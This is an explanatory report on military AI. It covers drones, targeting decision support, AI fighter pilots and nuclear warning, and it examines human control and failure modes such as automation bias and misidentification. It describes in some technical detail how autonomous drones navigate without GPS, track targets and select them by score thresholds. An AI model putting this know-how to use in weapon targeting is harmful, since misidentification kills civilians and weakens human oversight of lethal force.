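# AI in military drones, strategic planning and nuclear launch detection: risks and human oversight

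## What counts as military AI, and what does human control mean?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does military work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a video feed, ranking possible targets or drafting a plan of attack. Armed forces also use it for supply, maintenance and training, but most debate about its dangers concerns the use of force, particularly in three areas. AI helps drones navigate and home in on targets, and programs at headquarters propose targets and plans to commanders. AI may also help process data in nuclear warning systems, though to a lesser and much less public extent.

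The label covers several technologies that work, and fail, in different ways.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind, and many people would not call it AI. Engineers write down in advance which conditions trigger which action. A landmine, the crudest example, explodes under enough pressure. The Israeli Harpy drone, a more refined example, could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s. Engineers can describe a radar's signal beforehand, so the weapon only has to compare what its receiver picks up with a stored profile. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis from the online law and policy journal Just Security, classes the Harpy as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own definition, so a weapon may count as autonomous without using AI.

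A machine-learning system learns its rule from examples instead of having a programmer write it. Engineers collect thousands of examples, such as aerial photographs in which people have marked every tank, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. The trained program scores how closely a new image resembles the examples, and someone has to choose the score above which the system reports a tank. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, automatic target recognition of this general kind is already routine on drones in Ukraine. It is weakest when an image differs from the training examples, whether because of snow, smoke, new camouflage or a decoy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such changes of context among the main limits of military AI.

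Large language models (LLMs) learn from text and can answer questions, summarise reports and draft plans. The American company Scale AI has advertised an LLM to help planners choose the right munition for a target, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. CSET warns that LLMs can state wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it, which makes users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. An image recogniser that makes a mistake draws a box around the wrong object without giving reasons for it.

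### The targeting cycle

Armed forces treat an attack as a series of steps rather than a single decision. The steps are roughly the same everywhere: find something, identify it, decide what to do about it, strike, and assess the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides them a little more finely, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

1. **Find.** A sensor detects a possible launcher in an area that commanders have asked their staff to watch.
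2. **Fix.** Other sensors confirm what it is and where it is, precisely enough for an attack.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow it. If they lose it, the staff may have to go back to fixing or even finding it.
4. **Target.** Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of places they may not strike, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
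5. **Engage.** Someone confirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the operator of the weapon.
6. **Assess.** Sensors collect evidence of what the strike did, and the staff judge whether to attack again.

The time available to plan and approve a strike depends on whether the target is known in advance. For known targets, Air Force planners generally work 72 to 96 hours ahead, and the joint force commander approves the missions before authority passes to the crews. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, the entire sequence may have to fit into minutes. Commanders can then delegate approval, for instance to the director of the air operations centre, though authority over certain sensitive targets may sit above the joint force commander. According to the doctrine, working this fast leaves staff less time to coordinate and to match the weapon to the target, which can raise the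 risk to civilians and friendly troops.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or plans to a person who decides. It can assist at any of the six steps. It might flag the launcher in a satellite image, predict where it will go next, suggest a weapon and later estimate the damage. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It covers less of the cycle than decision-support systems can. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, say the two also differ in how they lead to harm. If the software mistakes a bus for the launcher, an autonomous weapon attacks the bus, whereas a decision-support system shows a wrong entry on a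 screen, which leads to harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it.

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person approves the attack, and the same equipment can be used either way. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system also becomes an autonomous weapon in practice, whatever its official description, if the operator approves everything that appears on the screen.

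CSIS argues that software which gathers sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once should itself count as an autonomous weapon, because the lethal choice happens there rather than in the drone. The American definition gives this argument some support, since it depends on who selects the target and does not mention hardware. But CSIS also expects such software to operate without a human operator "soon", which implies that it generally does not do so yet. As long as a person still makes each decision to attack, the software is decision support.

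### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually describe a loop of decisions, with a person "in the loop", "on the loop" (watching over it) or "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in American policy. An imaginary drone shows what they mean. It carries explosives, a camera and software that recognises armoured vehicles, and a unit sends it over a wooded valley where scouts have reported enemy tanks.

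With a **human in the loop**, the drone cannot attack until a person approves. For example, the software draws a box around a vehicle, and the operator studies the picture, decides the vehicle is an enemy tank and selects it. The drone may then use terminal guidance, which steers it automatically over the last stretch even if jamming has cut the radio link. American policy calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. But approval gives the operator control at only one moment. If a family walks out of the trees after the link is cut, the operator cannot call the drone back.

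With a **human on the loop**, the drone selects the vehicle and begins its attack, which continues unless a supervisor stops it. How much control the supervisor has depends on the radio link, how many other drones need attention and how many seconds remain before impact. The Pentagon counts this arrangement as a kind of autonomous weapon because the drone can attack without the supervisor's approval, even though the supervisor can override it.

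With a **human out of the loop**, the operator sets the area, time limit and type of target, launches the drone and has no further part. The operator must make every judgement before launch, including whether civilians use a road in the area and how long that assessment will hold. Blanchard and Bruun identify this as a central legal worry, since a judgement that was sound at launch may be out of date by the time the drone finds a target.

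These categories describe how a weapon is operated as much as what type of weapon it is. Just Security reports that the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, that Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, and that the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a human makes the final call on each attack. An outside observer could not tell which arrangement was in force by looking at the drone.

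The limits of the semi-autonomous category, in the middle of the spectrum, are also unclear. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group" as well as a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank in general does not. Just Security raises the case of a unit that sends a swarm of drones against one such formation, only for the tanks to scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation, and the answer determines whether a human or the software chose those targets.

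Officials use the vocabulary loosely too. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and cited the directive. Horowitz (2025) had already explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy contains no such requirement. The directive's text supports Horowitz, since it defines weapons that select and attack targets without an operator and sets out a procedure for approving them. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. There is also no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

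The directive's wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of early June, though no new version appears to be public. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. Correcting a planning program after the fact may be good enough, but a drone in its final dive has to be corrected within seconds.

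### Terms for error, crisis and nuclear warning

A person in the loop is a safeguard only if they sometimes reject the machine's output. Experiments in several settings have measured **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This bias is the main reason to doubt that requiring human approval amounts to human control.

**Escalation** is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. A border clash that grows into an air campaign is escalation, and so is a mistaken strike that draws in another country.

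**Early warning** means the satellites, radars and assessment procedures that detect and confirm a missile attack. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (**NC3**), the systems through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and give orders about nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, counts people and procedures as part of NC3 along with the equipment, and notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. **Launch on warning** is the option of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. It can leave a leader only minutes to decide, whereas other nuclear crises may allow days or weeks.

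### Why the three uses need separate evidence

The table compares the uses, with drone figures from CSIS, planning figures from the U.S. Air Force and nuclear timings from Shanahan.

| | Drones | Target selection and planning | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to decide** | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a fleeting target; 72–96 hours for a planned one | Minutes under launch on warning; days or weeks in other cases |
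| **Who decides** | A pilot and a commander, in a team of three to six for a typical strike | Commanders and their staffs, at several levels | The head of state or government, on the advice of a few officials |
| **How often** | Ukraine alone uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, most of them still dependent on a human operator | Daily in a major air campaign | Sensors watch constantly; no state has ever launched on a warning |
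| **One error** | The wrong person, vehicle or building hit | A wrong target, or a flawed method that puts many wrong targets on a list | At worst, a nuclear war |

How often a system is used affects how much anyone can learn about its reliability. If a drone's recognition program picks the wrong object on one flight in a hundred, it will make about a hundred mistakes over 10,000 flights, enough for investigators to look for a pattern and retrain the program. There has never been a large nuclear missile attack to test a warning system against, so engineers have to rely on simulations, missile tests and past false alarms. A good record with drones is therefore weak evidence that a warning system would perform well in a real attack.

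The tasks also differ in the kind of prediction they require. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. Software can accurately calculate a missile's path after its engines stop, because that path is largely a matter of physics. More computing power does not remove the uncertainty about what an enemy general will do tomorrow. Nuclear warning involves both kinds of prediction. Radars can establish where an object is heading, but deciding whether a rival would really launch an attack this morning requires a judgement about intentions.

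The value of a human check depends on how much time the person has. A staff officer with three days can ask for another photograph or call a colleague who knows the area, but a drone supervisor with ten seconds cannot. An experiment in which people catch a program's errors at leisure is therefore weak evidence that they would catch them in a hurry. Findings about junior operators also may not apply to a president woken at night.

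These uses of AI share some risks. Software trained in one setting can fail in another, whether it guides a drone or interprets radar data, and automation bias is a risk whenever a tired or hurried person uses a system that reports high confidence. The systems are also connected. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3, but he thought AI was almost certain to enter the conventional sensors and intelligence networks around it. An image-recognition program bought to find trucks could then influence what a leader believes about an enemy's missiles, without the leader knowing that AI was involved.

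## How does AI fly a drone and choose its target?

The small attack drones that both armies use in Ukraine, called first-person-view (FPV) drones, are remote-controlled aircraft in their basic form. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from a camera in the drone's nose and steers it into the target the unit has chosen. A radio link carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Longer-range drones also rely on satellite navigation, such as GPS, to work out where they are.

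### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

Both signals are weak when they reach the drone, and a transmitter near the target can drown them in noise. An FPV drone also comes in low, so hills and buildings may block its pilot's line of sight, and the pilot then loses the picture in the last seconds of the flight. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team until early 2025 and found the drones "highly susceptible" to jamming. Onboard software needs no radio link, so it can finish an attack that the pilot can no longer see.

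Jamming is one reason Ukraine wants autonomous drones. Another is that its outnumbered army wants machines to replace soldiers at the front, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews. Guidance software also shortens training, since a new operator can learn to use it in between half an hour and a day.

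Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some unspool a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries signals that radio noise cannot disturb. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that these drones arrived in 2024 and made much electronic warfare obsolete. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but its length limits the drone's range.

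### What the software takes over

**Navigation without satellites** lets a drone reach the right area after it loses GPS. The drone can estimate its position from motion sensors, but small errors build up quickly. If the sensors misread acceleration by a constant amount *a*, the position is wrong by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the drone 18 metres off course after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Software corrects this drift by comparing the camera's view of the ground with stored images of known places.

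American Tomahawk cruise missiles used this method in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. The unit that does this job on Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms, but a computer the size of a credit card can now do it. Russia fits one such module, called Susanin, to several types of drone. People still choose the destination, plan the route and load the images.

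For **detection**, software runs a trained image recogniser on each frame of the video and gives every object a label, such as "truck", and a score. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train small models on small sets of images because such models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. The average range of recognition in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can label infantry and tanks as well as civilian cars and minivans. The operator has to judge whether an object is a lawful target, because the label describes only what it looks like, not who owns it or who is inside.

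**Tracking** follows one object from frame to frame. At 30 frames a second, a truck travelling at 80 km/h moves about 75 centimetres between frames, so the program only has to search near the truck's last position. A simple tracker follows a patch of the picture without identifying what it shows, so the operator has to mark the right object.

**Terminal guidance** connects the tracker to the flight controls. If the target drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left, and it repeats this correction many times a second until impact. The operator chooses the target and commits to the strike. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and the operator cannot call off the strike in that time if the link is lost.

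**Target selection without an operator** requires little beyond the detection program, which already produces labels and scores. Engineers can add a rule that the drone should attack, say, the highest-scoring armoured vehicle in a given area if its score is high enough. AIN argues that existing hardware and software can do this, and that an attacker with enough cheap drones could tolerate a hypothetical error rate of 25%.

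All the human work happens before launch, so nobody can settle doubtful cases during the flight. That work includes choosing the minimum score an object needs for the drone to attack it. If the crew sets a low minimum, the drone will attack more of the wrong objects, but raising it makes the drone pass over real targets.

### One strike, flown three ways

Suppose a unit wants to destroy a supply truck on a road ten kilometres behind the enemy's front line.

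**When a pilot controls the drone throughout**, the crew of a separate reconnaissance drone spots the truck and passes on its position. The FPV pilot flies the attack drone to the road, finds the truck through the goggles and checks that it is the right one. The pilot then picks a point to hit, perhaps the engine, and dives. If a bus pulls alongside, the pilot can still turn the drone away, up to the last moment. If jamming cuts the video 300 metres from the truck, the drone will probably miss or crash.

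**With a marked target**, the flight is the same until the final approach. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of such a drone on an old car, which a reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot steered the drone by hand, selected the car and checked a monitor. A red flash showed that the guidance unit had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

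In the imagined strike, a person has still looked at this particular truck and decided to attack it. But if the truck passes behind a barn and a tractor comes out on the other side, the tracker could switch to the tractor. With the link jammed, the pilot could not see or correct the mistake.

**In a search**, nobody looks at the target before the attack. The crew loads images of the ground, a stretch of road to search and a list of vehicle types to look for. The drone uses its camera to find the road, then runs the detection program as it flies along it. The program might score an army truck 0.81 and a farmer's lorry 0.84 because the lorry looks more like the trucks in the training pictures. If the rule is to attack the vehicle with the highest score above 0.75, the drone attacks the farmer's lorry.

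### What Ukraine uses

Public accounts suggest that most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones attack a target that a human operator has marked. The best-known guidance unit is the TFL-1, a small camera and computer made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), an operator can mark a target, including a vehicle moving at 80 km/h, from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone completes the strike even if it loses all contact. NPR reports a shorter distance, with the software in control for the last 500 metres. The company's test team told NPR that humans select the target.

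The module is cheap enough to put on a weapon that is used only once. RBC-Ukraine (2025) put its cost at $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) reported that a complete drone with the TFL-1 would sell for 18,500 hryvnias. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes and can spend those points on equipment. The Fourth Law said strikes with its module would earn extra points.

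These drones were rare until recently. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. By October 2026, dozens of units were using a TFL-1 drone, according to NPR. A German-funded order of 50,000 Shrike FPV drones, with a similar system from the Swiss-American company Auterion, began to arrive in July 2026. *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes the same division of labour, in which an operator designates the target and the drone locks on and flies itself in.

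The Hornet, a longer-range drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, is harder to classify. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or more than 100 a day. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that the Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres and that most of the strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". A loitering munition is a drone that can circle over an area before it attacks.

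Janes's reference work lists autonomous detection, tracking and engagement among the Hornet's capabilities, but the source did not say how often an operator approved the target. A Russian security source quoted in the same article said that most Ukrainian drones of this kind fly pre-programmed routes and that operators still actively control some. A drone that follows a programmed route to a known fuel depot flies autonomously but does not choose its target. The figure of 10,000 therefore shows that AI guidance is now common on long-range drones, but not how many attacks had targets chosen by software.

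Broader studies also describe people as usually choosing the target. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a 2025 assessment by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, found that such drones generally still needed an operator for tasks like identifying the target. Kostiuk and colleagues agreed in February 2026 that people kept control of lethal decisions. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (September 2026), McAuliffe wrote that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years.

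### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous early report of an autonomous attack remains unresolved, partly because it is hard to tell from outside whether a person or the software chose a drone's target.

In March 2021 the United Nations panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, in which forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

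The panel established that the Kargu-2, a weapon advertised as having autonomous functions, was in Libya during the war in 2020, which mattered for its work on the embargo. It did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, nor did it say that one had killed anybody, though many headline writers did. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in saying so, but the panel published no software, flight records or testimony that would refute it. Whether anyone used the drone's autonomous functions to attack people is unknown.

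### The evidence on Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators have better evidence because some Russian drones come down without exploding. Not all of these drones are autonomous. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an operator of the Lancet, a widely used Russian loitering munition, described switching on an AI aid for the final approach. The aid guides the drone to a target that a person has already chosen.

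The V2U, a Russian propeller-driven drone, appears to go further, as Ukrainian military intelligence said it could search for and select targets by itself. It carries a camera, stored images of the terrain and a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots. Its first known use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, and by mid-May Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drones fly in groups of up to about six, with coloured wings that apparently help them recognise one another.

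Accounts differ on whether an operator can take control of the V2U. Long War Journal describes a router and a Ukrainian SIM card that could let a pilot fly it over the mobile phone network. CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists found no components for operator control in the drones they examined, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Both may be right, since the Russians have changed the design over time. An operator may have chosen the target if a wreck has a working modem, but if it has no receiver at all, nobody could have chosen the target during the flight, though the crew might have programmed it in beforehand.

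Missing antennas are also important evidence about a drone that killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, says the drone was flying in a group of about six Molniya drones, none of which was transmitting. Ukrainian experts found an unencrypted Nvidia computer containing terrain images and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

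The operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). People therefore chose a civilian site and left the exact point of impact to the software. This drone had less freedom to choose its target than one that searches a long stretch of road.

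The account relies mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts. But the American reporters saw similar computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they were its products. Meduza, citing the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, adds that Ukraine is running its own tests of drones that select targets in occupied Crimea.

### The attack on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones. Early counts ranged from 29 drones and nine deaths (NV, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026) to 35 drones and ten deaths (The Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine war latest*, 2026).

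Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, said that one jamming system over the city blocks satellite navigation and another cuts the radio links between drones and their operators. As a result, he said, the Russian drones were guiding themselves and attacking essentially "anywhere". If he is right, jamming has stopped Russian crews from steering drones to chosen buildings, but drones still hit the city.

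It is less clear whether the software was choosing targets. Beskrestnov pointed to the pattern of that day's strikes, and a scattered pattern would fit several explanations. For example, the drones might have recognised and selected buildings, or their camera navigation might have put them in the wrong place.

Beskrestnov also described two ways to program such a drone for when it loses guidance, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. The drone can keep looking for a target until its fuel runs out, or it can strike anywhere. The second option hardly needs AI. According to AIN, cheap modules like the Susanin handle navigation, while detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer such as the Jetson Orin.

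Some analysts think the daytime raids serve a technical purpose. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst cited by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, argues that Russia is using the city as a test range, calibrating its optical guidance and judging the damage from videos that residents post. Cameras would work better in daylight, but daytime raids would also frighten people at work, so the timing alone is weak evidence for his argument.

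### AI pilots for combat aircraft

A program that flies a fighter in a dogfight has to choose a turn, climb or dive many times a second, because both aircraft manoeuvre constantly. Engineers usually train such programs by reinforcement learning, in which the software flies many simulated fights and a scoring rule rewards the moves that lead to a win. In 2020 a program trained this way beat an experienced American F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

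DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could take over, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side won. The tests showed that a learned program could control a fighter at close quarters within safety rules, but they did not test whether it could tell friend from foe or judge whether to shoot.

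The Air Force plans to use such software in its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters and carry sensors or missiles. The software flies the jet and handles much of the tactics, while a person assigns the tasks and, under the Air Force's stated plans, authorises the use of weapons. Two designs first flew in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In early 2026 the Air Force was fitting them with mission software from two other companies, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It planned to make a first production decision in the fiscal year ending that September.

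## How often do AI-guided drones hit the right target?

Published hit rates for AI-guided drones usually measure whether the drone reached the object someone aimed it at. They do not measure whether that object was a lawful target, such as an enemy tank, or something the laws of war protect, such as an ambulance. A drone that destroys a farmer's lorry after mistaking it for an army truck therefore counts as a hit, while one that misses a tank and explodes harmlessly in an empty field counts as a failure.

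### Does the drone reach its target?

The best-known figure comes from CSIS's March 2025 study of Ukraine's drones, which reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, which CSIS called a three- to four-fold gain. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the software is terminal guidance, which takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

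How much AI guidance improves the success rate depends on the pilot's skill. Operators at the front told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10–15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30–50%. If guided drones succeed 70–80% of the time regardless of who flies them, a skilled pilot's success rate rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, and a novice's rises by far more.

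CSIS also reports that a unit often needs only one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers follow from the same percentages, so they are not separate evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per success on average, which is eight at 12.5% and about 1.3 at 75%.

The people CSIS interviewed included manufacturers, some of whom sell guidance systems. The study's percentages are best read as informed estimates rather than the results of a trial in which the same crews flew with and without the software. They are still plausible, because the software helps with two problems that make drones miss. The signal between pilot and drone can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200–300 metres,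 but a drone that locks on from further away can finish the attack without its radio link.

A successful strike is loosely defined. Operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, so it will probably hit the tank or trench but may miss its weakest point. A drone using the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, may disable a tank without destroying it.

The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 of them crash or lose contact before the pilot can lock on, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 75% for drones that locked on, but only 45% for all drones launched. A manufacturer might prefer to quote the higher figure, but a commander needs the lower one to decide how many drones to send.

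Other assessments from 2025 were much less favourable. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) wrote that June that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". The manufacturer said crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target for the guidance to work. The drones also had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres. ISW described footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

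Ukrainian pilots and developers made similar complaints in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. One pilot said the system his unit tested worked poorly against a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, found such systems most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, thought fibre-optic cables were "far more effective" than AI targeting.

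These accounts do not necessarily contradict CSIS, because they concern different tasks and products. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian technology group Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting worked best against fixed targets such as radars, 40 to 120 kilometres away, and that crews generally avoided it at the front line. Some of the poor results came from poor equipment. The head of the drone company Twist Robotics said that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest collapsed by June after another company sold cheap kits without training. A single success rate for all AI drones would combine attacks on fixed and moving targets, and results from well-configured drones and poor kits.

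The evidence from 2026 mainly concerns scale. ISW's judgement about scale is out of date because Ukraine uses the Hornet heavily, and the Hornet's long range fits Shipovich's account of where AI works best. Ukraine would be unlikely to use so many Hornets if they mostly missed, but the number launched doesn't show how often they hit the right target.

At shorter range, many units have instead chosen drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which can resist jamming without relying on software to finish the attack. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

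### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case in which a drone that apparently chose its own point of impact killed civilians.

The drone crashed into a wall before reaching the petrol station, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the *New York Times* investigation. The debris killed a 19-year-old university student and two men aged 41 and 48.

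The wreckage evidence that software was choosing the targets, which Meduza summarised, varies in strength:

- **The missing antennas.** Their absence suggests that nobody was steering the drones, but a drone flying to programmed coordinates would look the same.
- **The computer.** The Nvidia module could run target-recognition software, but it could also run camera navigation. Nvidia told the newspaper that the modules have many uses. The company does not sell them in Russia, although buyers can get them through resale markets, as Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, noted.
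- **The code.** This is the strongest evidence, since a program that only navigates has no need to recognise a propane tank. It depends, however, on the experts' own account of the code.

The evidence is less direct for the drone that killed the three people. The two wrecks the newspaper's reporters saw came from other drones, and its article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Meduza reports that officials could read the computer from the drone that struck the city, whereas Tu.no says the investigators analysed chips from drones that had not exploded. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack, and its officials say Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. AI target selection is therefore likely, though not certain, for the fatal drone.

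Better image recognition might not have saved anyone. The drone missed, but even if its software had identified the propane tanks perfectly, the drone would still have attacked the civilian site that people had chosen.

### Why image recognition fails in war

Unfamiliar surroundings cause some of the mistakes. Volkov said trees can confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. Bondar told Breaking Defense that pictures from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may not suit a low-flying attack drone, and that the type of camera also matters. Ukrainian developers therefore often train models for a specific sector of the front. A good result in open fields is weak evidence that the same model will work in a forest.

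Both armies also use inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage to mislead drones and their operators. CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main causes of confusion for both software and operators. Both can be true at different times, because engineers need examples of a new disguise before they can retrain a model, and a drone that attacks before then relies on old examples. The makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network that identifies drones by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type.

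Poor pictures also make targets harder to recognise. FPV drones often send low-resolution analogue video, and fog, snow and darkness hide details. Distance makes this worse. At 500 metres, a camera with a 120-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide covers about 1.7 kilometres of ground from side to side, so each pixel represents 2.7 metres and a seven-metre truck is fewer than three pixels long. A lens with a 40-degree view would make the same truck about 12 pixels long, but the pilot would see much less of the surroundings. Published recognition ranges are therefore of little use without details of the camera and the weather.

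Some legal categories depend on what people do, which appearance alone may not reveal. A surrendering soldier wears the same uniform as one still fighting. Raised hands in a single frame might mean surrender, or the soldier might be climbing out of a trench. A wounded soldier lying still can look like one taking cover. Soldiers do surrender when only drones are in sight. CSIS quotes a captured Russian who saw no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. A label such as "infantry" would have been correct throughout, but attacking him after he surrendered would have been unlawful.

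Even fairly accurate target-recognition software can make many mistakes if civilians greatly outnumber lawful targets. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 vehicles using a road are army trucks and the rest are civilian. If the software flags 90% of the army trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vehicles, it will flag 36 army trucks and 48 civilian vehicles, so more than half of its proposed targets are wrong. This share depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common army trucks are on the road.

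Older autonomous weapons mostly avoided this problem. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, notes that systems such as the Phalanx, an American naval gun, have mainly faced missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and more varied surroundings. The Phalanx's good record is therefore not evidence that a drone searching a road will hit the right target.

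### What the Vals AI tests measured

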